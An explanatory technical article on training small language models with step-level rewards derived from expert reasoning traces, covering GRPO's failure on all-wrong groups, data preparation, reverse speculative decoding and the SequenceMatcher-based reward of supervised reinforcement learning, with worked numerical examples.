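# Step-by-step rewards from expert reasoning traces for training small language models

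## Why final-answer rewards fail on problems a small model cannot solve

A language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine the probabilities. Small models, with roughly 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, run on modest hardware, and much research goes into improving them on multi-step tasks such as mathematics, calling software tools and repairing code.

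A small model, called the student, can learn such tasks from an expert, which is a human or a more capable model. The expert supplies an expert trace, which is a worked solution or record of actions that includes the intermediate steps. For example, if a problem asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, the trace would show that there are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and that subtracting the 6 multiples of 15 counted twice gives the answer, 47.

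The most direct way to use an expert trace is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the student to reproduce the trace token by token. For a problem $x$ with expert trace $y$, SFT minimizes $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a student with parameters $\theta$ writes exactly $y$.

Reinforcement learning trains the student on its own attempts. The student writes a response, called a rollout, a reward function gives it a numerical score, and the update makes high-reward responses more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, a program computes the score by comparing the final answer with a key or running a test suite on the code. This final-answer reward, which papers usually call an outcome reward, is easy to compute and hard to game, but it doesn't depend on anything the student wrote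 before the answer.

### How GRPO turns a group of answers into an update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind much of the work on small reasoning models. Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the student, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples several rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expectation. Each rollout's advantage is its distance from that average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

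$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The student's parameters then move so as to increase the objective

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}\Big]$$

where $i$ runs over the rollouts, $t$ runs over the tokens of each, and every token contributes

$$\ell_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

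The symbols have the following meanings:

- $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, often 8 or 16. $o_i$ is the $i$-th rollout, $|o_i|$ its length in tokens, and $R_i$ its reward, here 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over the rollouts sampled for them.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the student as it now stands. $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability it gives to token $t$ of rollout $i$, divided by the probability the same token had when the student wrote it.
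- The clip removes the incentive to push that ratio outside the range $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. With the common value $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that had a probability of 0.01 gains nothing from rising past 0.012 in one round.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student has drifted from a frozen reference copy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

The advantage $\hat A_i$ has no token index, so every token in a rollout gets the same advantage.

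If one of eight rollouts is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}/8$, or about 0.33. The correct rollout has an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. The update therefore pushes the probability of every token in the correct rollout up strongly and that of every token in the other seven down slightly.

If all eight rollouts are wrong, each reward is 0, the mean is 0, and every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) A harsher penalty does not help. *DAPO* (2025) gives wrong answers a reward of −1, but eight rewards of −1 average −1, so every advantage is still 0. A rollout with an error only in its last line gets the same advantage as one that is nonsense throughout.

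Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, put this in a general form. With right-or-wrong rewards and $k$ correct rollouts out of $G$, they prove that the update for a prompt equals

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\big)$$

where $\bar s_+$ is the average direction in parameter space that makes the correct rollouts more probable, and $\bar s_-$ the same for the wrong ones. The identity sets clipping and the drift penalty aside and covers the first update after sampling. The factor in front is the group's standard deviation: 0.5 when four of eight are correct, 0.33 when one is, and 0 when none is.

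### How often every answer is wrong

If the student solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent attempts is all correct or all incorrect with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For hard problems, nearly all of this probability comes from the second term, the chance that every attempt fails.

| Success rate $p$ | Groups of 8 with no update | Groups of 64 with no update |
|---|---|---|
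| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Larger groups help a good deal at 5% and hardly at all at 0.1%, for eight times the sampling.

Real problem sets contain many prompts that are unlikely to produce an update. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, which gives Llama-3.1-8B's solve rate over 64 attempts on each of 215,608 problems. Groups of eight attempts would produce no update on 44% of the problems, and groups of 64 would produce none on 17%. These figures include problems that are too easy as well as those that are too hard. Llama never solved 4.0% of the problems. Bay and Yearick assume that no group size would help with these, which is probably a little too strong, since the model would still miss a problem with a true success rate of 1% on all 64 attempts more than half the time.

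In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) counted the prompts on which the student earned no reward. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, these made up 45.6% of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 82.9% of the harder DAPO-MATH set. After one pass of GRPO training, the shares fell to 39.9% and 78.2%. The 7-billion-parameter model did only slightly better on the harder set, where its share fell from 79.2% to 77.5%. The training settings capped responses at 512 tokens for the smaller model and 2,048 for the larger. A response cut off before its answer counts as wrong, so the models may have failed on some prompts because they ran out of tokens.

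Size only partly explains why a model fails to solve a problem. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that 40.2% of prompts never produced a correct rollout during a whole GRPO run with Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 10.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3% for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B is smaller than Qwen2.5-7B, but its developers had already trained it heavily on mathematics with reinforcement learning.

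A prompt whose sampled answers are all wrong can still become solvable indirectly, because all prompts share the same parameters and progress on somewhat easier ones may carry over (*LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)*, 2026). This carry-over seems weak when nearly all the prompts are hard. Liao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 4,500 prompts that had gone unsolved in an earlier run, with 32 rollouts each. Plain GRPO gained little and lost accuracy as training went on, which they attributed to overfitting on the few prompts the model could solve. The drift penalty also still applies when the advantages are zero, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that it can then pull the student back towards its starting point on the prompts it most needs to learn. Many recent recipes, including theirs, set the penalty's weight $\beta$ to zero, in which case the prompt contributes nothing to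 the update.

### Discarding the groups that agree

The standard response to uninformative groups is dynamic sampling, which *DAPO* introduced. The trainer samples a group of rollouts for each prompt, discards the group if the rollouts are all correct or all wrong, and keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups. Each update then uses the same number of useful prompts. In the paper's experiments on a 32-billion-parameter model, adding dynamic sampling raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50.

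Dynamic sampling makes better use of the prompts the student sometimes solves, but it only discards the others, which Liao and colleagues note tilts training towards easier problems. A trainer could instead keep sampling a hard prompt until it has one success and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that this takes an expected $1/p + 1/(1-p) - 1$ rollouts, where $p$ is the success rate. That is about 10 rollouts at a success rate of 10%, 100 at 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. At zero, the expected number is infinite. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls this region the "dead zone". If every prompt in the training set lies there, dynamic sampling discards every group and the batch never fills.

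In *MAG*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to carry out tasks on live websites. After SFT, the agent completed 6.9% of the test tasks. Ten configurations of plain GRPO produced no lasting gain. Gan and colleagues report that dynamic sampling did not help either, because on most tasks the agent never succeeded.

### Why copying the expert is an imperfect remedy

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on expert traces gives the student correct solutions to hard problems that its own sampling doesn't produce, but it also trains the student to match the expert's wording. The loss weights every token equally, so connecting words count as much as the number the solution depends on. If the expert wrote "there are 33 multiples of three", the loss penalizes a student that would write "100 divided by 3 leaves 33 whole multiples".

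*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a weak student trained on a small set of long traces tends to overfit, copying the surface of the demonstrations and reasoning poorly on new problems. This may not happen with a large and varied set. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests a further reason imitation can fail, which is the gap between expert and student. Experts make leaps that a small model cannot follow, and human authors omit steps that seem obvious to them, so the student learns to reproduce reasoning it cannot work out itself. SFT also shows the student only the expert's partial solutions, but in use the student must continue from its own, including any mistakes.

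SFT is still useful, and trainers often run a short round of it before reinforcement learning to teach the student a response format. The expert traces can also be used to score what the student writes. Deng and colleagues do this in their method, supervised reinforcement learning, which rewards each step for its similarity to the expert's.

### Rewarding steps and crediting steps

A step is one unit of a solution that a scorer can judge on its own, such as a calculation, a numbered paragraph or a tool call. A step reward, which papers also call a dense or process reward, is any reward computed from these units. A training update can use the same step reward in different ways.

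*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) describes the difference between final-answer and step-level rewards using each token's credit, the number that multiplies its log-probability gradient in an update. Under a final-answer reward, token $h$ of rollout $g$ has credit $c_{g,h} = A_g$, which is the same for every token in the rollout. Step-level credit adds a term that varies within the rollout, $c_{g,h} = A_g + w_{g,h}$, so an update can make one step more likely and another step in the same response less likely.

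Suppose the student attempts the counting problem eight times and gets it wrong every time. An expert trace has four steps: count the threes, count the fives, count the overlap, and combine. One rollout gets the first two steps right and scores 1, 1, 0, 0. The other seven get only the first right and score 1, 0, 0, 0. The simplest step reward averages these scores, which gives 0.5 for the first rollout and 0.25 for the rest. Because the rewards now differ, the GRPO formula again gives advantages of 2.65 for the first rollout and −0.38 for the others. But each advantage applies to the whole response, so training reinforces the first rollout's two wrong steps as strongly as its two correct ones.

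*DeepSeekMath* already contained a version of GRPO with step-level credit. It normalizes all the step scores in the group together, and gives each token the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onwards. On the same eight rollouts the two schemes give these advantages:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better rollout, averaged score | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.65 |
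| Better rollout, step-level credit | 1.95 | 0.35 | −1.25 | −0.63 |
| Other seven, averaged score | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Other seven, step-level credit | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.25 | −0.63 |

Step-level credit separates the good half of the better rollout from the bad half. However, the probability of the correct first step in the other seven rollouts still falls slightly, because the sum used to credit that step includes the errors that follow.

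The same scores can thus be used for either kind of update, and a method described as using process rewards may only average them. Agrawal and colleagues discuss a common family of these methods, in which a process reward model (a trained model that scores intermediate steps) rates each step and the trainer combines the ratings into one number per response by taking their product or minimum. This is enough to produce an update from a group of wrong responses, since GRPO only requires that the rollouts' scores differ.

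A dense reward may sometimes work better when it is applied evenly to the whole response than when it is concentrated on the turns that made progress. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) compared the two on an agent that works over several turns. Applying the reward evenly raised the agent's average score over five training runs from 0.522 to 0.563. Concentrating the same advantage on the turns that made progress gave 0.510, and did worse than the even version in all five runs. Rounding the dense reward to three levels kept 96% of its lead over a right-or-wrong reward, so in that setting most of the benefit came from getting any update at all from groups of attempts that all failed, which give a right-or-wrong reward nothing to compare.

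## Collecting expert traces and dividing them into steps

Rewarding a student model for steps that resemble an expert's requires expert solutions that can be divided into steps. Preparing the data involves choosing problems, obtaining traces, checking their answers, dividing them into steps, building training examples and holding some out for validation, in that order. Much of the research on small models starts from s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 difficult questions in mathematics, science and logic. Each question comes with a reasoning trace and a solution from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model.

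### Choosing problems

Which problems are worth collecting depends on the student. Deng and colleagues target those that the student solves in almost none of its attempts.

*Learning What to Learn* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts problems by difficulty, based on 64 solutions to each sampled from the student model. A problem is simple if at least 75% of the samples are correct, medium if 25% to 75% are, and hard if fewer than 25% are. These labels apply only to that student, so a different student needs new samples.

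If no suitable problem set exists, a stronger model can write one, though many of its problems will fail quality checks. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) had Gemini models write physics problems and kept only those that other model calls rated "Excellent" on every quality measure and that GPT-5 then solved. This left 1,106 of 1,452 easy problems (76%) and 631 of 1,500 hard ones (42%). Such filters remove a larger share of the hard problems, which are the ones that most need a step reward.

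### Checking the traces

Trainers usually check expert traces by rejection sampling, in which the expert attempts each problem several times and the trainer keeps the attempts that reach the right answer. Woodward and colleagues drew five attempts per problem from each of three models. They used open-weight models because the makers of many proprietary models do not reveal the full reasoning. Rejection sampling removes many problems when the expert is weak. Kim, Seo and Lee (2025), in *In Their Own Words*, found that a 7-billion-parameter expert solved only 234 of the 1,000 s1K questions.

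A trace can reach the right answer through invalid steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines grade-school problems in which a program can check the whole trace. Among correct answers, the share with an invalid trace was 0.5% on problems that took 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. These rates may not carry over to DeepSeek-R1, but they suggest that checking only the answer is riskier for long solutions than for short ones.

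In SFT, bad steps may do little harm. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports on models trained from scratch on problems with formally checkable traces. Training on traces whose steps were unrelated to the problem worked about as well as training on correct ones. Bad steps matter more with a step reward, because it scores the student's steps against the expert's. If the expert's step is wrong, a student that writes the right one loses reward.

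Deng and colleagues define an expert trace as one that reaches the correct answer, but the only filter they describe for their mathematics data checks its format. Woodward and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write problems and found that, before any review, fewer than 5% had ambiguous statements or wrong reference solutions.

### From a solution to a set of prompts

DeepSeek-R1's output for each s1K-1.1 question contains a long, informal stretch of reasoning and a shorter final solution. Deng and colleagues took their steps from the final solution, which they had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrite as a numbered list. Each step has a short title, such as "Isolate x", followed by the equations and operations. The instructions included two worked examples and told Gemini to follow the original solution rather than solve the problem itself.

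They then discarded any solution that failed a format check, but do not report how many. They also held out 60 questions for validation, so at most 940 remained for training. The number discarded matters because long or untidy solutions are probably the most likely to fail the check, and those may well belong to the harder questions.

The earlier problem of counting the multiples of 3 or 5 up to 100 shows what happens next. In this format the expert's solution would read:

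1. **Count the multiples of 3.** 100 ÷ 3 = 33.3, so there are 33.
2. **Count the multiples of 5.** 100 ÷ 5 = 20, so there are 20.
3. **Count the multiples of both.** 100 ÷ 15 = 6.7, so there are 6.
4. **Combine the counts.** 33 + 20 − 6 = 47.

If $x$ is the problem and $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the expert's steps, the solution gives $N-1$ training prompts:

$$x_k = [x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}], \qquad k = 1,\dots,N-1$$

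The student must continue prompt $x_k$ with a step of its own, and the scorer compares that step with $y_k$. Four steps therefore give three prompts:

| Prompt | What the student sees | Expert step for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The problem | 33 multiples of 3 |
| 2 | The problem and step 1 | 20 multiples of 5 |
| 3 | The problem and steps 1 and 2 | 6 multiples of both |

Under this definition the last step is never a target, so the number 47 appears nowhere in the training data. The student can think at any length before it answers, but its answer must contain only the next step, and the reward doesn't depend on the thinking. Deng and colleagues also found that including the next step's title in the prompt helped. Prompt 2 would then end with "Count the multiples of 5", and the student would write the rest of that step.

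Each prompt contains all the earlier steps, so an expert's error in step 2 of a ten-step solution is the target of one prompt and part of the context of seven more. This overlap is also a reason to hold out whole questions. If a trainer held out individual prompts at random, the training set would contain other prompts from the same solutions, some with the held-out step in full. Deng and colleagues used their 60 questions to choose among checkpoints (saved copies of the student) over up to 30 passes through the data.

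### Commands as steps in software repair

Records from software agents are easier to divide into steps. Deng and colleagues used 5,000 trajectories in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed bugs in code repositories and the final patch passed a correctness check. At each turn, the agent writes prose and then a command, such as one that lists every Python file in the repository. They count only the command as the step. The agent's software already marks where each command begins and ends, so they did not need a second model to rewrite anything.

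The 5,000 trajectories became 134,000 training examples, or about 27 each. Another 30 trajectories were kept entirely out of training and gave 650 validation examples. In the illustrated example, the prompt contains the expert's previous two commands and their outputs, whereas a mathematics prompt contains the entire solution so far.

A working patch shows that the trajectory succeeded as a whole, but not that every command in it helped. An expert may open the wrong file or repeat a search before finding the bug, and each of these detours becomes a step for the student to match.

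### How large a step should be

Small steps give more prompts and more specific feedback, but they tie the student more closely to the expert's way of writing. If each step is a single token, the smallest possible size, the method resembles SFT. Deng and colleagues compared their numbered steps with the largest possible step, the whole solution, and the numbered steps did better by 1.7 points on average.

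Line breaks don't reliably mark where steps begin. Woodward and colleagues tried to classify their student model's errors by judging its reasoning line by line, but gave up. One logical step, such as applying an integration identity, often ran over several lines, and some lines contained several operations. Judging whether a line was correct also required seeing the surrounding derivation.

Woodward and colleagues switched to giving a strong model the reference solution with numbered lines and asking only for the step boundaries. Unlike having Gemini rewrite the solution, this cannot alter the text. For long reasoning traces, they added a first pass that deletes repetition, abandoned attempts and filler but forbids rewording, since a model asked to summarize might silently correct the mistakes. This reduced traces of 10,000 tokens to 5 to 15 steps. They used the steps for diagnosis, not for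 rewards, but a trainer who wants to use DeepSeek-R1's informal reasoning as an expert trace faces the same problem.

Some tasks don't divide well. Deng and colleagues say their method may be poorly suited to tasks that rely more on holistic intuition than on a chain of separate steps.

### Problems with several valid routes

A fixed trace records one route to the answer. After the step "there are 33 multiples of 3", a student could count the 14 multiples of 5 that are not multiples of 3 and add them to get 47. The expert's next step contains the number 20, so a scorer that compares text would give the student a lower score for a correct step. Giving the student the title of the next step reduces this problem, because the title reveals which route the expert took, but it also gives the student less practice at choosing a route.

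Woodward and colleagues allowed for alternative routes when comparing a student's solution with the reference. They gave the judge the whole reference solution and had it match equivalent operations wherever they occurred, so the student's steps could come in a different order. They accept that this can miss errors in very unusual solutions. They also had to specify conventions in the problem statement, such as the sign of the spacetime metric, because two correct derivations could otherwise end in different numbers. In a few cases, the stated conventions gave away much of the solution. After they corrected these cases, a validation score of about 60% fell to 54%.

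### What each kind of method needs

Not every step reward needs numbered solutions. The data depend on how the scorer works:

| How the scorer works | What the trainer must collect | Expert available during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the student's step with the expert's | Fixed traces with clean step boundaries | No |
| Recomputes intermediate results | Solutions with checkable calculations | No |
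| Uses a critic trained to tell good steps from bad | Expert traces, often with corrupted copies as negative examples | No |
| Asks the expert about the student's own steps | Problems, and an expert to query | Yes |

GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, suits the second kind. Its human-written solutions mark each calculation, so a program can extract the intermediate results without a model. A program or a model can also easily make corrupted copies by changing a number or an operation in a correct trace. A live expert avoids the problem of fixed routes, but the trainer pays for every query.

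### Evidence on the gap between expert and student

A stronger expert solves more problems and makes fewer errors, but its traces are not always the best ones for a small student. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, ran SFT on ten students with solutions to the 7,500 training problems in MATH. One comparison set long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that explores and backtracks, against short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The other set a 72-billion-parameter expert against a 3-billion-parameter one. In each comparison they kept only the problems that both experts had solved. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, and these are the results for the seven smallest students:

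| Student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B expert | 3B expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

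All five students of 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short traces, and every larger student did better with long ones. The expert's size had a less consistent effect, since only the three smallest students did better with the small expert's traces. Some of these differences are too small to mean much. Two of the five benchmarks, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, contain only 40 and 30 problems, and each student answered each problem once.

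Mixing the two kinds of trace worked better than using either alone. Trained on one part long traces to four parts short, Qwen2.5-3B had an average score of 45.9. Its responses averaged about 1,250 tokens, compared with 3,385 after training on only long traces and 576 after training on only short ones.

Training on long traces can also make a small model's output repetitive. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on long DeepSeek traces got stuck repeating itself in over 60% of its wrong answers. Student models trained on the shorter Gemini traces from the original s1K repeated themselves less.

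Training on short expert solutions can also lower a small model's accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter base model on human-written solutions, and its accuracy fell from 22.6% to 8.0% on MATH and from 30.3% to 7.2% on GSM8K. *Learning on the Job* (2025) reports that Llama-3.2-1B scored lower on the GSM8K test questions after a full pass of training on human solutions to those same questions. The paper's explanation is that the model first picked up the solutions' very terse style and only later memorized their content.

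Traces seem to make better training data when they more closely resemble the student's own writing. Woodward and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student on traces from each of their three experts. The base model scored 39.4% on their easy problems. Training on traces from the least proficient expert, Qwen3-30B-A3B, raised this to 58.4%, compared with 50.4% for gpt-oss-120B, 47.3% for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and 50.4% for all three pooled. Woodward and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-30B-A3B's traces were closest to the student's own in length and in how often they backtracked. *Hint Tuning* (2026) likewise reports that traces a model had written itself made better training data than those of DeepSeek-R1.

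Nearly all of this evidence comes from SFT, in which the student must reproduce the whole trace. Deng and colleagues' reward avoids part of the difficulty because it leaves out the expert's long reasoning and lets the student generate its own before each step. But if the expert's steps are too large for the student to approximate, all the rollouts will score about equally badly and the update will again be small. Deng and colleagues warn that the student must already be competent enough to earn scores that vary.

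### Reverse speculative decoding

Kim and colleagues tried to remove the mismatch while generating the trace. Ordinary speculative decoding speeds up a large model by having a small one propose tokens for the large one to check. Their method, reverse speculative decoding (RSD), swaps the roles. The expert proposes each token, and RSD keeps it if the student gives it a probability of at least 1%. Otherwise, RSD samples a token from the student's distribution, and the expert continues from there. The two models must share a vocabulary, and the trainer must be able to run both token by token.

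The expert was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had itself trained on s1K-1.1, and the student was Qwen3-0.6B. With 16 attempts per problem, RSD produced correct traces for 180 of the 234 questions that the expert could solve alone. For the remaining questions, Kim and colleagues trained on only the first 128 tokens of a failed attempt, on the theory that a solution may start well even if it ends badly. They then ran SFT and averaged accuracy over four benchmarks:

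| Training data | Tokens with probability under 1% for the student | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 25.95% |
| s1K-1.1 traces | 6.70% | 20.64% |
| The 7B expert's traces | 2.98% | 20.34% |
| The student's own correct traces | 0.00% | 25.80% |
| RSD, 0.3% threshold | 2.02% | 24.45% |
| RSD, 1% threshold | 0.09% | 27.21% |
| RSD, 10% threshold | 0.06% | 26.41% |

At the 1% threshold, the student rejected only 0.64% of the expert's tokens. The gain over the base model is small, at 1.3 points. The RSD data also differ from s1K-1.1 in more than their unlikely tokens, because they contain far fewer complete traces. The comparison between thresholds is better evidence because the procedure is otherwise the same, and the version with more unlikely tokens made the student worse. The expert's contribution also matters, because the student did not improve when trained on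 its own traces, which contained no unlikely tokens. This held even when Kim and colleagues allowed 203 attempts per problem to match the computation RSD used.

RSD traces do not transfer between students. Traces made with Qwen3-0.6B lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score from 39.29% to 34.84%, while traces made for Qwen3-1.7B itself raised it to 41.80%. For Llama-3.2-1B, tailored traces made almost no difference (8.50% to 8.59%). Repeating the procedure on the trained student made it worse. Any method that relies on tailored traces may therefore need to rebuild its library of expert traces for each new student.

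A later revision of the work calls the method Interleaved-Policy Distillation. The summary *Reasoning Traces Tailored for Small Models* reports that the method raised Qwen3-0.6B's score from 24.55 to 29.72 over seven benchmarks. It also reports that replacing unlikely tokens during generation worked better than removing unsuitable traces or ignoring unlikely tokens afterwards. *Interpolated Policy Distillation* (2026) introduces a separate method with the same initials, which blends the expert's and student's probabilities for each token. The paper reports the largest benefits for weak students.

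Trainers can save compute by choosing among traces that already exist. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) reuses responses saved from the expert's own reinforcement learning. The responses that were most probable for the expert also tended to be highly probable for the students, so a trainer could perhaps rank responses by the expert's saved probabilities without running the student.

### Different data for different stages

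He and colleagues adapt the traces one step at a time and use different problems for SFT and reinforcement learning. They first tested the order of difficulty on GSM8K with two students, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. For the same number of training tokens, medium problems followed by hard ones gave a higher pass@8 (the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct) than any single difficulty or a mixture.

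Before the hard problems enter training, a procedure called Bridge scores each step of the expert's trace in three ways. For importance, a judge model rates how much the solution suffers when the step is missing. For jumpiness, the judge rates the size of the logical gap between the step and what comes before it. Difficulty comes from the student itself:

$$D_i = -\frac{1}{|s_i|}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(s_{i,t}\mid q, s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}, s_{i,<t})$$

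Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th step, $|s_i|$ is its length in tokens, $q$ is the question and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. The score is high when the student assigns low probability to the expert's wording, so it is roughly a step-level version of RSD's token-level measure.

Bridge edits each step according to its scores. It keeps an important step that is smooth and easy, and adds intermediate reasoning to an important step that follows abruptly from the one before. If the counting solution went straight from "33 and 20" to "47", for example, Bridge would add the step that subtracts the 6 numbers counted twice. It shortens steps that are wordy or less important, and drops unimportant ones that are hard or abrupt. When an important step is too difficult, Bridge rewords it more simply and also makes it a separate training example, in which the student predicts that step from the ones before it.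 These examples are close to the prefix prompts that Deng and colleagues build, but the student learns from them by SFT.

Reinforcement learning then uses only problems on which at least one rollout succeeds. For each of the others, the trainer picks one wrong response that came reasonably close, and a stronger model finds the first error in it. The next round of SFT uses this diagnosis to teach the student to identify the error, write the correct next step from the point just before it, and solve the problem from the beginning. The stronger model must therefore be available between rounds, but not during them. On two student models and five benchmarks, He and colleagues report consistent improvements over standard SFT, distillation and reinforcement-learning methods. Deng and colleagues instead keep the problems that the student never solves in reinforcement learning and change the reward.

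## Scoring a step by how closely its text matches the expert's

Supervised reinforcement learning (SRL), which Deng and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, scores a student's step by how much of its text matches the expert's. A standard Python function compares the two texts, so training doesn't require a second model or a way to check the mathematics. However, a wrong step can score higher than a correct one.

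### The reward for one step

Given the problem and the expert's steps so far, the student writes its private reasoning between two markers and then writes one step. The reward depends only on that step, provided the response follows the format:

$$r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{2M}{T} & \text{if the response follows the format} \\[4pt] -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$T$ is the combined length of the student's step and the expert's, and $M$ is the total length of the runs of characters that match. SequenceMatcher, from Python's *difflib* module, finds these runs. It finds the longest run that appears in both steps, then searches the text to the left of that run and the text to the right in the same way, until nothing more matches. Identical steps score 1, and steps with no characters in common score 0.

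Suppose the expert's step is "x = 4", which has five characters including the spaces. Any five-character reply makes $T$ equal to 10:

| Student's step | Correct? | Matching text | $M$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 4 | Yes | All of it | 5 | 1.0 |
| x = 5 | No | "x", "=" and both spaces | 4 | 0.8 |
| 4 = x | Yes | "=" and both spaces | 3 | 0.6 |

The gap can be wider in longer steps. When counting the multiples of 3 or 5, the expert's second step is "100 ÷ 5 = 20, so there are 20." A student that writes "100 ÷ 5 = 25, so there are 25." is wrong but matches 28 of the 30 characters and scores 0.93. A student that writes "There are 20 multiples of 5." is right but scores 0.41. Python's documentation suggests treating scores above 0.6 as close matches. That may work for prose, but a single digit can make an arithmetic step wrong.

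Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, had already used the same reward, including the −1 for bad format, to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to fix software bugs. They compared the model's whole patch with the one the project's developers had accepted, whereas SRL applies the reward to one step at a time. They matched text because running the tests of real software projects is expensive, and many projects lack a working environment. The trained model also improved on five kinds of task outside bug fixing, including mathematics, while an SFT model built from the same bug reports got worse on average. A text-matching reward can therefore teach more than copying, at least in a large model. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, criticize such rewards for relying on "superficial string similarity".

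### Quirks of the matching function

The score can depend on which string the program passes first. In an example from Python's documentation, "tide" and "diet" score 0.25 in that order and 0.5 in reverse. The two words share no run longer than one letter, so the function takes the earliest match in the first string. With "tide" first, it matches the "t", but "t" is the last letter of "diet", so nothing after it can match. With "diet" first, it matches the "d" and then the "e". Ties like this matter most for very short steps.

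SequenceMatcher can also miss shared phrases in long steps. By default, if the second string has at least 200 characters, it treats a character as junk when its repeats after the first occurrence make up more than 1% of the string. In a 200-character step, that means any character that appears more than three times, which would include the space and many ordinary letters. A match generally has to start from a rarer character, so the function can overlook a shared phrase that has none.

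*Issue 2986*, a report on Python's bug tracker, describes how this rule fails when a sequence contains only a few different characters. In one example, comparing 199 copies of the letter "y" with the same string preceded by an "x" correctly gives a score of 0.9975. With 200 copies in each string, the rule takes effect and the score falls to 0.

A mathematics step with a title, a sentence and a line of equations can easily exceed 200 characters. Switching the rule off takes one extra argument, but Deng and colleagues do not report whether they did. Anyone reproducing SRL should probably switch it off.

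### From scores to advantages

SRL uses the scores as the rewards in GRPO. Suppose the student writes eight rollouts for the prompt whose expert step is "x = 4". One contains "x = 4", four contain "x = 5" and three contain "4 = x". The mean score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.13. The last column shows what happens if one of the three "4 = x" rollouts also breaks the format:

| Student's step | Score | Advantage | Advantage with one format failure |
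|---|---|---|---|
| x = 4 | 1.0 | 1.89 | 0.75 |
| x = 5 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 4 = x | 0.6 | −1.13 | 0.08 |
| Bad format | −1.0 | – | −2.59 |

Even when every rollout follows the format, the update makes the wrong step "x = 5" more probable and the correct step "4 = x" less probable. But it reinforces an exact match with the expert's step most strongly. As exact matches become more common, the mean reward rises, and once it passes 0.8, the advantage of "x = 5" turns negative. Training can therefore correct the error if the student sometimes writes the expert's step exactly.

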